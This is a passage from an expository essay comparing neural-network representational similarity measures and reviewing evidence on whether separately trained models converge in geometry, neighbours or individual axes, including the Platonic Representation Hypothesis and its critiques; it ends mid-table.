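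Linear regression, a simpler relative of CCA, predicts each unit of one network from all the units of the other. The result depends on which network is used as the predictor.

### Keeping only the neighbours

The mutual nearest neighbours score finds the k inputs closest to each input in both networks and counts how many the two lists have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = the average, over all inputs, of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

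It ignores exact distances. Even if we warp a representation nonlinearly, the score stays at 1 as long as every input keeps the same neighbours. But halving the second axis changes the neighbours. A's nearest neighbour was B, and now C and D are both closer. With k = 1, and ties broken alphabetically, the halved copy scores 0.5. With k = 2 it scores 0.75, and with k = 3 it must score 1, because each input has only three possible neighbours.

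*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also uses two related scores. The paper defines cycle-kNN as the share of inputs we return to after stepping from the input to one of its neighbours in one network, then to one of that neighbour's neighbours in the other. CKNNA is a form of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both networks.

Neighbour lists describe a representation only locally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds a global measure. For each network, it links all the inputs into one tree with the shortest total link length, then counts the links that the two networks' trees share. For our four inputs, the tree for the original version is A–B, A–C and A–D, and the tree for the halved version is A–C, A–D and B–C, so the overlap is two thirds.

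The same paper has versions of both scores that take distances into account. These put the two networks' distances on a common scale, then give each shared link a weight of exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ), where d and d′ are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. The paper describes the second setting as moderate, but it gives a link almost no weight unless the two lengths are nearly equal.

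### From strict to lax

The next table shows which changes leave each score the same. The results for Procrustes and one-to-one matching apply to the versions that report an angle, and those for RSA apply to the version that uses ordinary distances and ranks.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotations and reflections | All invertible linear maps | Anything that keeps neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
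| One-to-one matching | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| RSA | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Same | Same | Changes | Same |

The first three columns are increasingly general, because reordering units is a special case of rotation or reflection, which is a special case of an invertible linear map. The last column doesn't continue this sequence, because halving an axis is a linear change that alters the neighbours, while many nonlinear changes preserve them. CCA and mutual nearest neighbours both ignore many changes, but not all the same ones.

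| Measure | Rotated | Halved | Stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 45° | 18° | 24° |
| Procrustes | 0° | 18° | 24° |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| RSA | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Which copy is most like the original depends on the measure. The halved copy is closer to the original than the stretched one under Procrustes but further away under CKA and RSA, while CCA shows no difference.

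The table doesn't list every option. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) imagine one network that lays its inputs out on a flat sheet and another that rolls the same sheet up. Procrustes and CKA rate the two as very different because rolling brings distant parts of the sheet close together, but distances measured along the surface stay the same. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino think these surface distances reveal more about what a network is computing. That may often be right, but the difference matters for a next layer that can only take weighted sums, because it cannot unroll the sheet.

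### A high score cannot show that only geometry is shared

A structural realist about networks would want to claim that separately trained networks share a geometry and that they share nothing further, such as individual axes. A CKA score near 1 is evidence for the first claim, at least for the directions of highest variance, but not for the second.

CKA is 1 when the original layer is compared with an exact duplicate, where every unit has a match, and also when it is compared with the rotated copy, where no unit does. The score therefore doesn't show whether the axes agree completely or not at all.

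This mistake is easy to make because the measures are often introduced with a reason for ignoring axes. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that researchers often care less about what individual neurons respond to than about distances and angles. That interest is a good reason to choose a rotation-invariant measure, but it isn't evidence that the neurons have nothing in common.

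*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) shows how much such a measure can miss. Raju's score splits a layer's units into two random halves, computes the distances between inputs from each half, and checks whether the two halves rank those distances in the same order. A high score means that half of the units are enough to recover the geometry. Raju took a representation that scored 0.903 and rotated it so that its axes lined up with its main directions of variation. The score fell to almost zero, while CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1.000. Because this test compares a representation with a rotated copy of itself, it doesn't show whether real networks share their axes. But it does show that CKA can miss a change that would matter to anyone who studies a network by looking at some of its units.

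A low score on a rotation-invariant measure does rule out a full match between units, because two networks whose units matched one to one would also have matching geometries. To show that the networks share only their geometry, we would need a high score on a rotation-invariant measure and a low score on one that rotation affects, such as one-to-one matching. Ideally, the low score would be no better than a random rotation would give. The structural realist therefore needs evidence about individual axes as well as geometry.

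Worrall had this second kind of evidence. Historians could read what Fresnel said about the ether and see that physicists no longer believed it. Worrall didn't infer that physicists had abandoned the ether from the survival of Fresnel's equations.

The same problem arises at each level of strictness. A CCA score of 1 doesn't show that two geometries differ, and matching neighbours don't show that the distances differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) describes this in terms of an observer with limited abilities. Two representations can look different to an observer who can only rotate them and identical to one who can apply more flexible transformations.

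### Why measures disagree in practice

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 image models, all trained on the ImageNet-1k dataset. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then tested how clearly each similarity measure separated the families. Their statistic, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical standard deviation of the scores.

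| Measure | What it compares | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Units, matched nearly one to one | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Activations after the best linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Weighted sums of units | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Weighted sums of units | 1.02 |

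Soft matching extends one-to-one matching to networks of different sizes. Among the measures that fit one network to another, from soft matching to linear regression, those that allow more flexible mappings have a lower d′, meaning they are worse at distinguishing networks with different architectures or training. Someone using RSA would conclude that architecture and training clearly affect a network's representations, while someone using SVCCA might hardly notice an effect.

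Geometry best distinguishes the families here, which seems to conflict with the idea that geometry is what all networks share. The two are compatible, though, because d′ measures how well the families separate, and they could separate cleanly even if every pair of models scored highly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the information a linear map can extract may be more uniform across families, but they leave open whether this reflects a common solution, the demands of the task or a weakness of the measures. The last explanation is plausible, since they also report that the two CCA scores are noisy, and noise alone would lower d′.

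Wu and colleagues cite a proof that RSA and CKA are equivalent under suitable centring, which helps explain their nearly equal results. In their usual forms, the two measures can still rank models differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that both depend on the same underlying features but weight them differently, and that redundant features increase the disagreement. The same paper proves that a linear CKA score close enough to 1 guarantees a high Procrustes similarity and a high score for a form of linear regression, but a high regression score does not guarantee a high CKA score.

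Sometimes the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of measure. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) studied how speech models represent vowels. As an independent standard, they used a phonetic map that places vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They ranked 27 representations by how well they matched this map in fifteen languages. The rankings from RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated with each other at 0.94 to 0.97, partly because all three put controls such as untrained networks near the bottom. Among the 16 representations that were not controls, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91.

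They then varied which vowels they compared. Pre-trained models matched the map better than simple features of the sound's spectrum did, by 0.0545. But two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would get estimates of this advantage that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of categories made almost no difference.

The four points show how this can happen. RSA between the original and halved copies was 0 with all four inputs, but it is −1 without D and +1 without B. Four points are an extreme case, but a representational geometry always depends on which inputs were chosen, and no invariance of the measure can correct for a bad choice.

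### Which claims are meaningful

Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent properties of things, offers a general way to think about these choices. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by the changes they permit, and on this approach a claim is meaningful only if it stays true under all of those changes. The claim that 20°C is "twice as hot" as 10°C isn't meaningful, because it depends on where the scale puts its zero. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68° and 50°. But the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as big as the rise from 20°C to 25°C in Fahrenheit too, so that comparison is meaningful.

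We can apply the same test to activations. If we permit rotations, "the first unit's activation is zero for C" is not meaningful, because it is true of the original and false of the rotated copy. "A is closer to B than to C" is meaningful, because it stays true under every rotation. If we permit all invertible linear maps, that claim is no longer meaningful, because it is false of the halved copy. "The midpoint between A and B is also the midpoint between C and D" is still meaningful, because all these maps preserve midpoints.

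The test also applies to the scores. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers often interpret them "on an ordinal scale", so only their order counts. We can then say that one pair of networks is more similar than another, but not that it is twice as similar, and averages become unreliable. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a lower average than scores of 0.6 and 0.6, but squaring all four gives the first two the higher average without changing the order of the scores. This matters for convergence because evidence of a trend usually involves averaging over many pairs of models. Unrelated networks can also score well above zero by chance, so a raw score has no fixed zero point.

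Khaous and Wisniewski deal with part of this problem by giving each measure two reference points, an untrained network's score and a perfect score. Across the fifteen languages, the raw advantage of pre-trained models was 0.047 on RSA, 0.029 on CKA and 0.012 on Procrustes, a roughly fourfold difference. As a share of the distance between the reference points, the advantage was 9.4, 8.7 and 6.7 per cent respectively.

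The analogy with temperature is limited. We know which changes of scale to permit because we know that Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, but which changes to permit for a network is part of what is in dispute. Kornblith and colleagues have a good argument for permitting rotations. If a network's initial weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations is as likely to follow any given course as training on the original ones, which isn't true of stretched activations. But this argument concerns how networks start out and learn. The result of Godfrey and colleagues suggests permitting only reordering and positive rescaling of the units just before a ReLU. It is then meaningful to say that some unit is inactive for C and D but active for A, and a rotation-invariant measure will not detect this difference.

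## Whether the individual axes of a representation also converge

If the individual units of different networks match more closely than a shared geometry alone would produce, the claim that networks share only relations is false. Researchers have looked for such a match using measures that are sensitive to rotation, and have found it in one common kind of image network.

### Why some axes might be special

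In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) contrast two hypotheses about separately trained networks. The arbitrary basis hypothesis, which they also call "geometry is all you need", holds that the networks learn similar geometries with randomly rotated axes. The convergent basis hypothesis holds that the axes agree too. Khosla and Williams suspect that nonlinearities such as ReLU favour agreement, because ReLU acts only along the coordinate axes.

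The optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, could also single out the axes. Plain gradient descent takes the same step however we rotate the coordinates that describe the weights. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the course of training depends on the coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step divides each number by its own size, which gives (1, 1), apart from the step's sign and length. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step is (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates.

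There is some evidence that ReLU cannot be the whole explanation. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used the outputs of various image models to predict one person's brain responses to photographs. They then repeated this using only the most useful units, both with the original outputs and after rotating them at random. In some vision transformers, a small group of the original units predicted the responses much better than an equally small group of rotated ones, even though no nonlinearity acts on those outputs. Training with captions or without labels also produced more specialised units than training on ImageNet labels did. Robinson and Bonner describe weight-by-weight optimisation as a leading explanation.

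These outputs belong to a transformer's residual stream, its running list of numbers. We can largely rotate the stream without changing the transformer's predictions, so we would least expect to find special axes there.

But two networks can each have special axes without having the same ones. An optimiser might concentrate some information in a single unit in every training run, though the information might be different each time. To test whether the axes converge, we have to compare the networks with each other.

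### A test that permits only reordering

Soft matching pairs up the units of two networks and averages the correlations between partners. Let xᵢ be the activations of unit i in one network across all the inputs, and yⱼ those of unit j in the other, each with its average subtracted and scaled to length one. The score is

s(X, Y) = max Σ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ),

taken over all tables P of non-negative weights whose rows each sum to 1/Nₓ and whose columns each sum to 1/Nᵧ, where Nₓ and Nᵧ are the numbers of units. If the networks are the same size, the best P pairs the units one to one. Otherwise a unit can divide its weight among several partners.

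Averaging each unit's similarity to its closest match is simpler than soft matching, but it would make a very wide layer score as similar to almost any other layer. Khosla and Williams describe two uncorrelated networks and a larger third network that contains the units of both. The simpler method scores the third network as perfectly similar to each of the others, while soft matching gives 0.5.

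A soft-matching score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For the four inputs in the previous section, the best matching between the original and its rotated copy has correlations of 0.45 and 0.89. The copy therefore scores 0.67, the average of the two, although neither of its axes is an original axis. To get a baseline, researchers apply a random rotation Q to one network's representation and compute the score again. If the original axes were arbitrary, this rotation would not change the score on average. The rotation preserves the geometry, so if the score falls, the original axes must have agreed more than the geometry required.

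### Image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues found that some features appeared reliably across several networks, but others did not. Groups of units spanned similar low-dimensional spaces in different networks, but the individual axes within those spaces differed.

To get a clearer answer, Khosla and Williams compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and increased the rotation in small steps from no rotation to a full random rotation. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers. It did so for networks that differed only in their starting weights, for two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on two different sets of photographs.

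Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the test on larger networks. They trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from different starting weights and compared corresponding layers. Each range below spans the lowest to highest value across layers.

| Architecture | Matching score | After random rotation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10–202% |
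| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22–81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42–90% |

The percentages that Kapoor and colleagues call drops presumably show how far the original score exceeded the rotated one, since a positive score cannot drop by 202 per cent. The excess ranges from slight to large across layers. Some rotated scores are also high, and anyone who saw only the 0.79 for ResNet50 would overestimate how much the units have in common.

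The geometry matched well. A rotation fitted one network's representation to another's nearly as closely as an unrestricted linear map did, so allowing stretching and shearing improved the fit only slightly. Convolutional networks therefore seem to share most of their geometry and some of their axes.

Vision transformers gave a different result. Kapoor and colleagues compared the class token, the part of the residual stream that collects information about the whole image, in separately trained copies of one transformer. A rotation again aligned the copies nearly as well as a linear map, but random rotation made no statistically detectable difference to the matching scores. Together with Robinson and Bonner's result, this suggests that transformers can have special axes without sharing them, although the two experiments used different models and measured different things.

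Brains may also have matching axes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of stimulus. They also list possible benefits of such axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring.

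In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether such axes help performance. They trained 180 small image classifiers, pushing some towards the axes of a reference network and others away from them. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were significantly more accurate. This is only weak evidence that some axes work better than others, because the reference was itself a trained network, so imitating it could help for other reasons, and soft matching also responds to geometry. A fairer comparison would change the axes while keeping the geometry fixed.

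### Neurons in language models

Each block of a transformer also contains a feed-forward layer, whose units, called neurons, do pass through a nonlinearity one by one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons across five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, then subtracted the highest correlation found after approximately rotating the other model's layers at random. They called a neuron universal if this excess averaged more than 0.5.

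In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed the threshold of 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Many of the universal neurons had a clear function. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the threshold is arbitrary, but the conditions favoured finding matches, since the models compared with each other had the same architecture and training data.

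Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74 per cent after 100,000 steps to 5.71 per cent after 300,000. With a threshold of 0.4, it rose from 9.58 to 11.33 per cent. The size of the share therefore depends on the threshold, but it increased under both. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

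They also report that setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, this means about 95 per cent of the neurons in these layers have almost no effect on the predictions, which is hard to believe without a replication. The more modest claim that universal neurons matter more than most is plausible, since Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons tend to have unusually large weights.

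### Features spread over several units

Comparing units could also understate what networks share. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Two networks could then represent the same features but mix them differently. A unit that mixes three independent features equally has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a unit that represents just one of them.

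Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tried to separate the mixed features using sparse autoencoders. These are networks that convert a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number corresponds to one feature. Longon and colleagues prove that the features of two networks would match perfectly if both networks mixed the same sufficiently sparse features, the mixing met a technical condition that keeps the features distinguishable, and the autoencoders recovered the features exactly.

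They then trained small networks to store 64 known features in 32 units. Two such networks each represented nearly all the features, but almost every unit's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Soft matching on the autoencoders' features gave a much higher score, approaching 1. With only 8 units the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had stored few of the same features.

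For pairs of real image networks, matching features instead of units raised the score in a deep layer of both ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In an intermediate layer, it raised the score for the transformer but lowered it for ResNet50. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may be constructing new features instead of recovering existing ones. Nandan and colleagues cite a similar study by Michael Lan and others, who found significant agreement between sparse-autoencoder features in different language models.

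Even a perfect match between features might not show that anything beyond relations converges. If one representation is an exact rotation of another, every direction in it has a counterpart in the other that responds identically to every input. Matching features would then follow from the matching geometry, but matching units would not, because a rotation can change which directions the units lie along.

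A structural realist could reply that a unit's activations are relational too, because they show which inputs activate the unit more than others. Shared axes would then be further shared structure. This is fair, but in this sense everything in a table of activations is a relation among inputs, so no experiment could show that anything other than structure converges. Someone who identified the structure with the distances before seeing the results made a more interesting claim, and the convolutional networks are evidence against it.

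### What equal outputs guarantee

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how closely two models' representations must agree if their outputs agree. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved one such theorem, called linear identifiability, in 2021. It applies to models in which the probability of label y given input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the model's representation of the input and g(y) is a list of d numbers for the label. Most classifiers and language models end in a step like this.

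The central argument is short. If y₀ is any fixed label, then

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities, its right-hand side must have the same value. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for d chosen labels y, and let L′ be the matrix for the same labels in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If the labels are varied enough for both matrices to be invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input.

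The map A need not be a rotation, since g can compensate for a stretched axis in f, just as the next layer's weights can. Equal outputs therefore guarantee a perfect CCA score at this layer, but not equal distances or angles, let alone matching units.

Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with nearly equal outputs can still have dissimilar representations. Suppose that for a photograph of a dog, one model gives "jellyfish" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. The two sets of probabilities are almost identical, but the logarithm in the argument above is about −14 for the first model and about −28 for the second. With the same g, the second model's representation of the photograph must lie about twice as far out in the direction that separates the two labels. If such differences vary from one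 photograph to the next, no linear map will relate the two representations.

The theorem also covers only the representation that enters this final step. In earlier layers, we can still rescale the units without changing the function the network computes. Armenta (2026) did this to trained image classifiers in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value gave a perfect score when comparing the original and rescaled versions.

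A stronger guarantee holds for models that learn to match images with captions. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, consider models that represent each image and each caption as a vector of length one and learn to give matching pairs a high dot product. They prove that if the dot products of two models agree on a small but varied set of images and captions, a linear map relates the two models' vectors. The map must keep every vector at length one, so it cannot stretch them and must be a rotation or reflection.

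They also argue that models trained on different datasets should produce matching dot products. Their proof assumes that both datasets come from one underlying distribution, and that curators chose images and captions independently of each other. The second assumption is doubtful, since curators often discard pairs whose captions fit the images badly. Still, the prediction did well in tests on several families of models, including CLIP and SigLIP. After subtracting the averages, Gupta and colleagues fitted a rotation using images alone, and it also brought the two models' representations of text into close agreement.

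The claim that only geometry converges is most likely to hold here. Applying the same rotation to the image and caption representations leaves every dot product unchanged, so the training objective does not depend on the choice of axes, although the optimiser still might.

### When shared relations bring shared axes with them

Under some conditions, networks that agree linearly must also agree unit by unit. *Contravariance Theory* proves this for networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The theorem compares the weighted sums that units compute before the nonlinearity. Suppose that at two successive layers, one network's sums are an exact linear function of the other's, apart from a constant shift and with no information lost. Then every unit used for the task in the earlier layer must match a unit in the other network, up to scale. With ReLU, a unit counts as used if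 its sum is negative for some inputs and positive for others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight.

The proof relies on ReLU's bend at zero. Here are three evenly spaced points in a two-unit layer, before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Before ReLU | After ReLU | Rotated, before ReLU | Rotated, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
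| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

In the original network, the first unit outputs 0, 0, 1. The rotated network's outputs are still evenly spaced on a straight line, and a linear map keeps them evenly spaced, so it cannot produce 0, 0, 1. Rotating the axes before the nonlinearity therefore removes the linear agreement after it.

How many units must match depends on the difficulty of the task. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and m the smallest number of used units with which a network of that architecture could do the task equally well. At least a fraction m/d of the units must match. If a layer has 512 units and the task requires 384 of them, at least three quarters must match. A second theorem assumes linear agreement only at the last layer, and no redundant units in any layer. Under these assumptions, all the earlier layers have matching units, except for a vanishingly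 small set of possible weights.

Both theorems have approximate versions, but nobody has yet calculated their constants for a real network, or measured m. *Contravariance Theory* uses the continued improvement of larger models to suggest that m/d is often moderate or high, but this is indirect evidence at best. Training might also favour the exceptional weights, though there is no particular reason to think so. Kapoor and colleagues raise a different doubt. In their image networks, most of the agreement in geometry appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. This suggests that shared data and architecture produce much of the agreement, however difficult the task is. But they tracked only geometry over time, not units, so units could still match for a different reason.

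For transformers, the first theorem applies to the feed-forward and attention parts of each block but not to the residual stream. This fits the failure to find shared axes in the class token and the discovery of universal neurons in feed-forward layers. But if a language model uses most of its feed-forward neurons, the theorem suggests that more of them should be universal than the 1 to 5 per cent found. Perhaps the GPT-2 models don't agree closely enough for the theorem to apply, or many of their neurons are dispensable.

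Under the theorem, two networks can also share all their axes but differ in their distances, because the theorem doesn't fix how many copies of each unit a network has. If we give the four-input network four copies of its first unit, its geometry has the same shape as the version with the second axis halved. The RSA score between this network and the original is 0, although every unit in each has an exact counterpart in the other. For networks like these, the axes would converge, but the distances would depend partly on how many copies of each unit a network happened to have.

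## Which relations converge once chance similarity is removed

Since 2024, four papers have analysed nearly the same comparisons between language models and image models. They disagree about whether the models increasingly share distances, neighbours or something in between.

### The original trend

Huh and colleagues named the Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. They give three reasons to expect networks to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They make a separate argument that the representation networks converge on would reflect reality.

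Their first test used 78 image models with various architectures, training methods and datasets. They grouped the models by average performance on visual tasks, then measured how many nearest neighbours the models in each group shared on photographs of places. The most capable models shared more neighbours with each other than the weak ones did.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared image models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions as paired inputs. If the caption of a cathedral lies close to ten other captions in a language model, we can check whether their images lie close to the cathedral's image in an image model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, shared the most neighbours with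 language models, but shared fewer after further training on ImageNet labels. In a separate test, longer and more detailed captions also increased the number of shared neighbours.

The highest score was only about 0.16, so the models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would share about 0.1 of ten. The agreement is therefore far above chance but still low, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

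### How unrelated networks get high scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues, argues that many similarity scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer.

The pairs of inputs that CKA adds up include each input paired with itself. In a very wide layer, random activations for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so every input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. This is true of any two wide random layers, so CKA rates them as alike. If two layers of d units contain independent noise, with the same variance in every unit, linear CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, this gives:

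| Units in each layer | Linear CKA by chance | Mutual nearest neighbours by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly in a limited number of directions, so the chance level of CKA is lower than it would be if they varied equally in all directions. It still tends to rise with width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it also raises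 scores more for large models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that the caption of the cathedral might now go with a picture of a beetle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the best score over all pairs of layers again, and repeat this several hundred times. Let c be the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is then

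(s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below c. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large pair scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so an apparent increase with size has become a decrease.

The correction worked as intended on artificial data. Calibrated scores stayed at zero for independent noise and rose when Gröger and colleagues added a signal shared by both representations. For CKA, the calibrated scores were also close to those from an existing mathematical correction.

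### Results for 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. They paired twelve language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with seventeen image models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the image models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
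|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Unbiased CKA leaves out each input's similarity to itself. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs, because shuffling takes a lot of computation for that measure.

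The trend in neighbour relations hardly changed, while the trend in the global measures became much weaker but did not vanish from all of them. A correlation of 0.45 is hard to interpret here because the 204 pairs contain only twelve different language models. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance on CKA, so the result casts doubt only on whether global similarity grows.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are "converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's discussion of relatives in the *Categories*. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because models can have the same neighbours but different geometries. The researchers found a similar pattern for videos and their descriptions, although agreement on neighbours grew clearly only with the larger video models.

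They also claim that distances to neighbours don't match across models, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a version of CKA in which similarity falls very quickly with distance. At the narrowest setting, two points 0.5 apart count as about four millionths as similar as two identical points. Nearly every input is then similar only to itself, so the raw scores are close to 1 for almost any pair of models. The calibrated scores were about zero, but a measure this narrow might miss real agreement.

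Landau and Keren take these findings as support for their philosophical criticism of the Platonic hypothesis, and suggest that some of the reported alignment is spurious correlation. This is a fair criticism of the CKA results but not of the nearest-neighbour results, where the trend remained after testing for spurious correlation. Their main objection is that similarity cannot determine what a representation is about, which would apply even if every similarity score were 1.

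### Does distance matter more than scale?

Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on distances. Gröger and colleagues' results could therefore mean that models agree locally but not globally, or that they agree on which items are related but not on how closely. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by Junwon You and colleagues, uses four measures to try to distinguish these explanations.

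| | Ignores length | Requires similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared neighbours | Shared neighbours, weighted by agreement in distance |
| Global | Shared links of the shortest tree | Shared links, weighted by agreement in length |

The shortest tree counts as global because it has to connect every input, even across widely separated clusters. Junwon You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, the same sizes of model family and the same shuffling procedure. They found that tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and that the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

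They then required the shared links to have similar lengths, with a smaller τ again being stricter. The next table shows how much of each score remained, along with a simple prediction.

| τ | Local score kept | Global score kept | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Some of the fall from 85.6 to 5.8 per cent is built into the measure. If the gaps between the logarithms of a link's two lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.17, the predicted share of the score that remains is 1/(1 + 0.17/τ). A gap of 0.17 means that one length is about 19 per cent greater than the other. The assumed distribution alone nearly reproduces the results, so the fall mostly reflects a typical difference of roughly that size between the lengths of shared links.

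Agreement to within a fifth is not impressive either, since distances between points in a high-dimensional space are often similar anyway. The shuffling test doesn't help much here. All 204 local scores remained significant at τ = 0.01, but shuffled pairs have few neighbours in common, so a real pair can score higher without their distances matching especially closely.

The change in the trend with model size is better evidence. Junwon You and colleagues calculated rank correlations between size and similarity within each model family. These correlations depend only on the order of the scores, so a stricter τ would not change them if it shrank every score by the same factor.

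| Size of | Scale | Lengths ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
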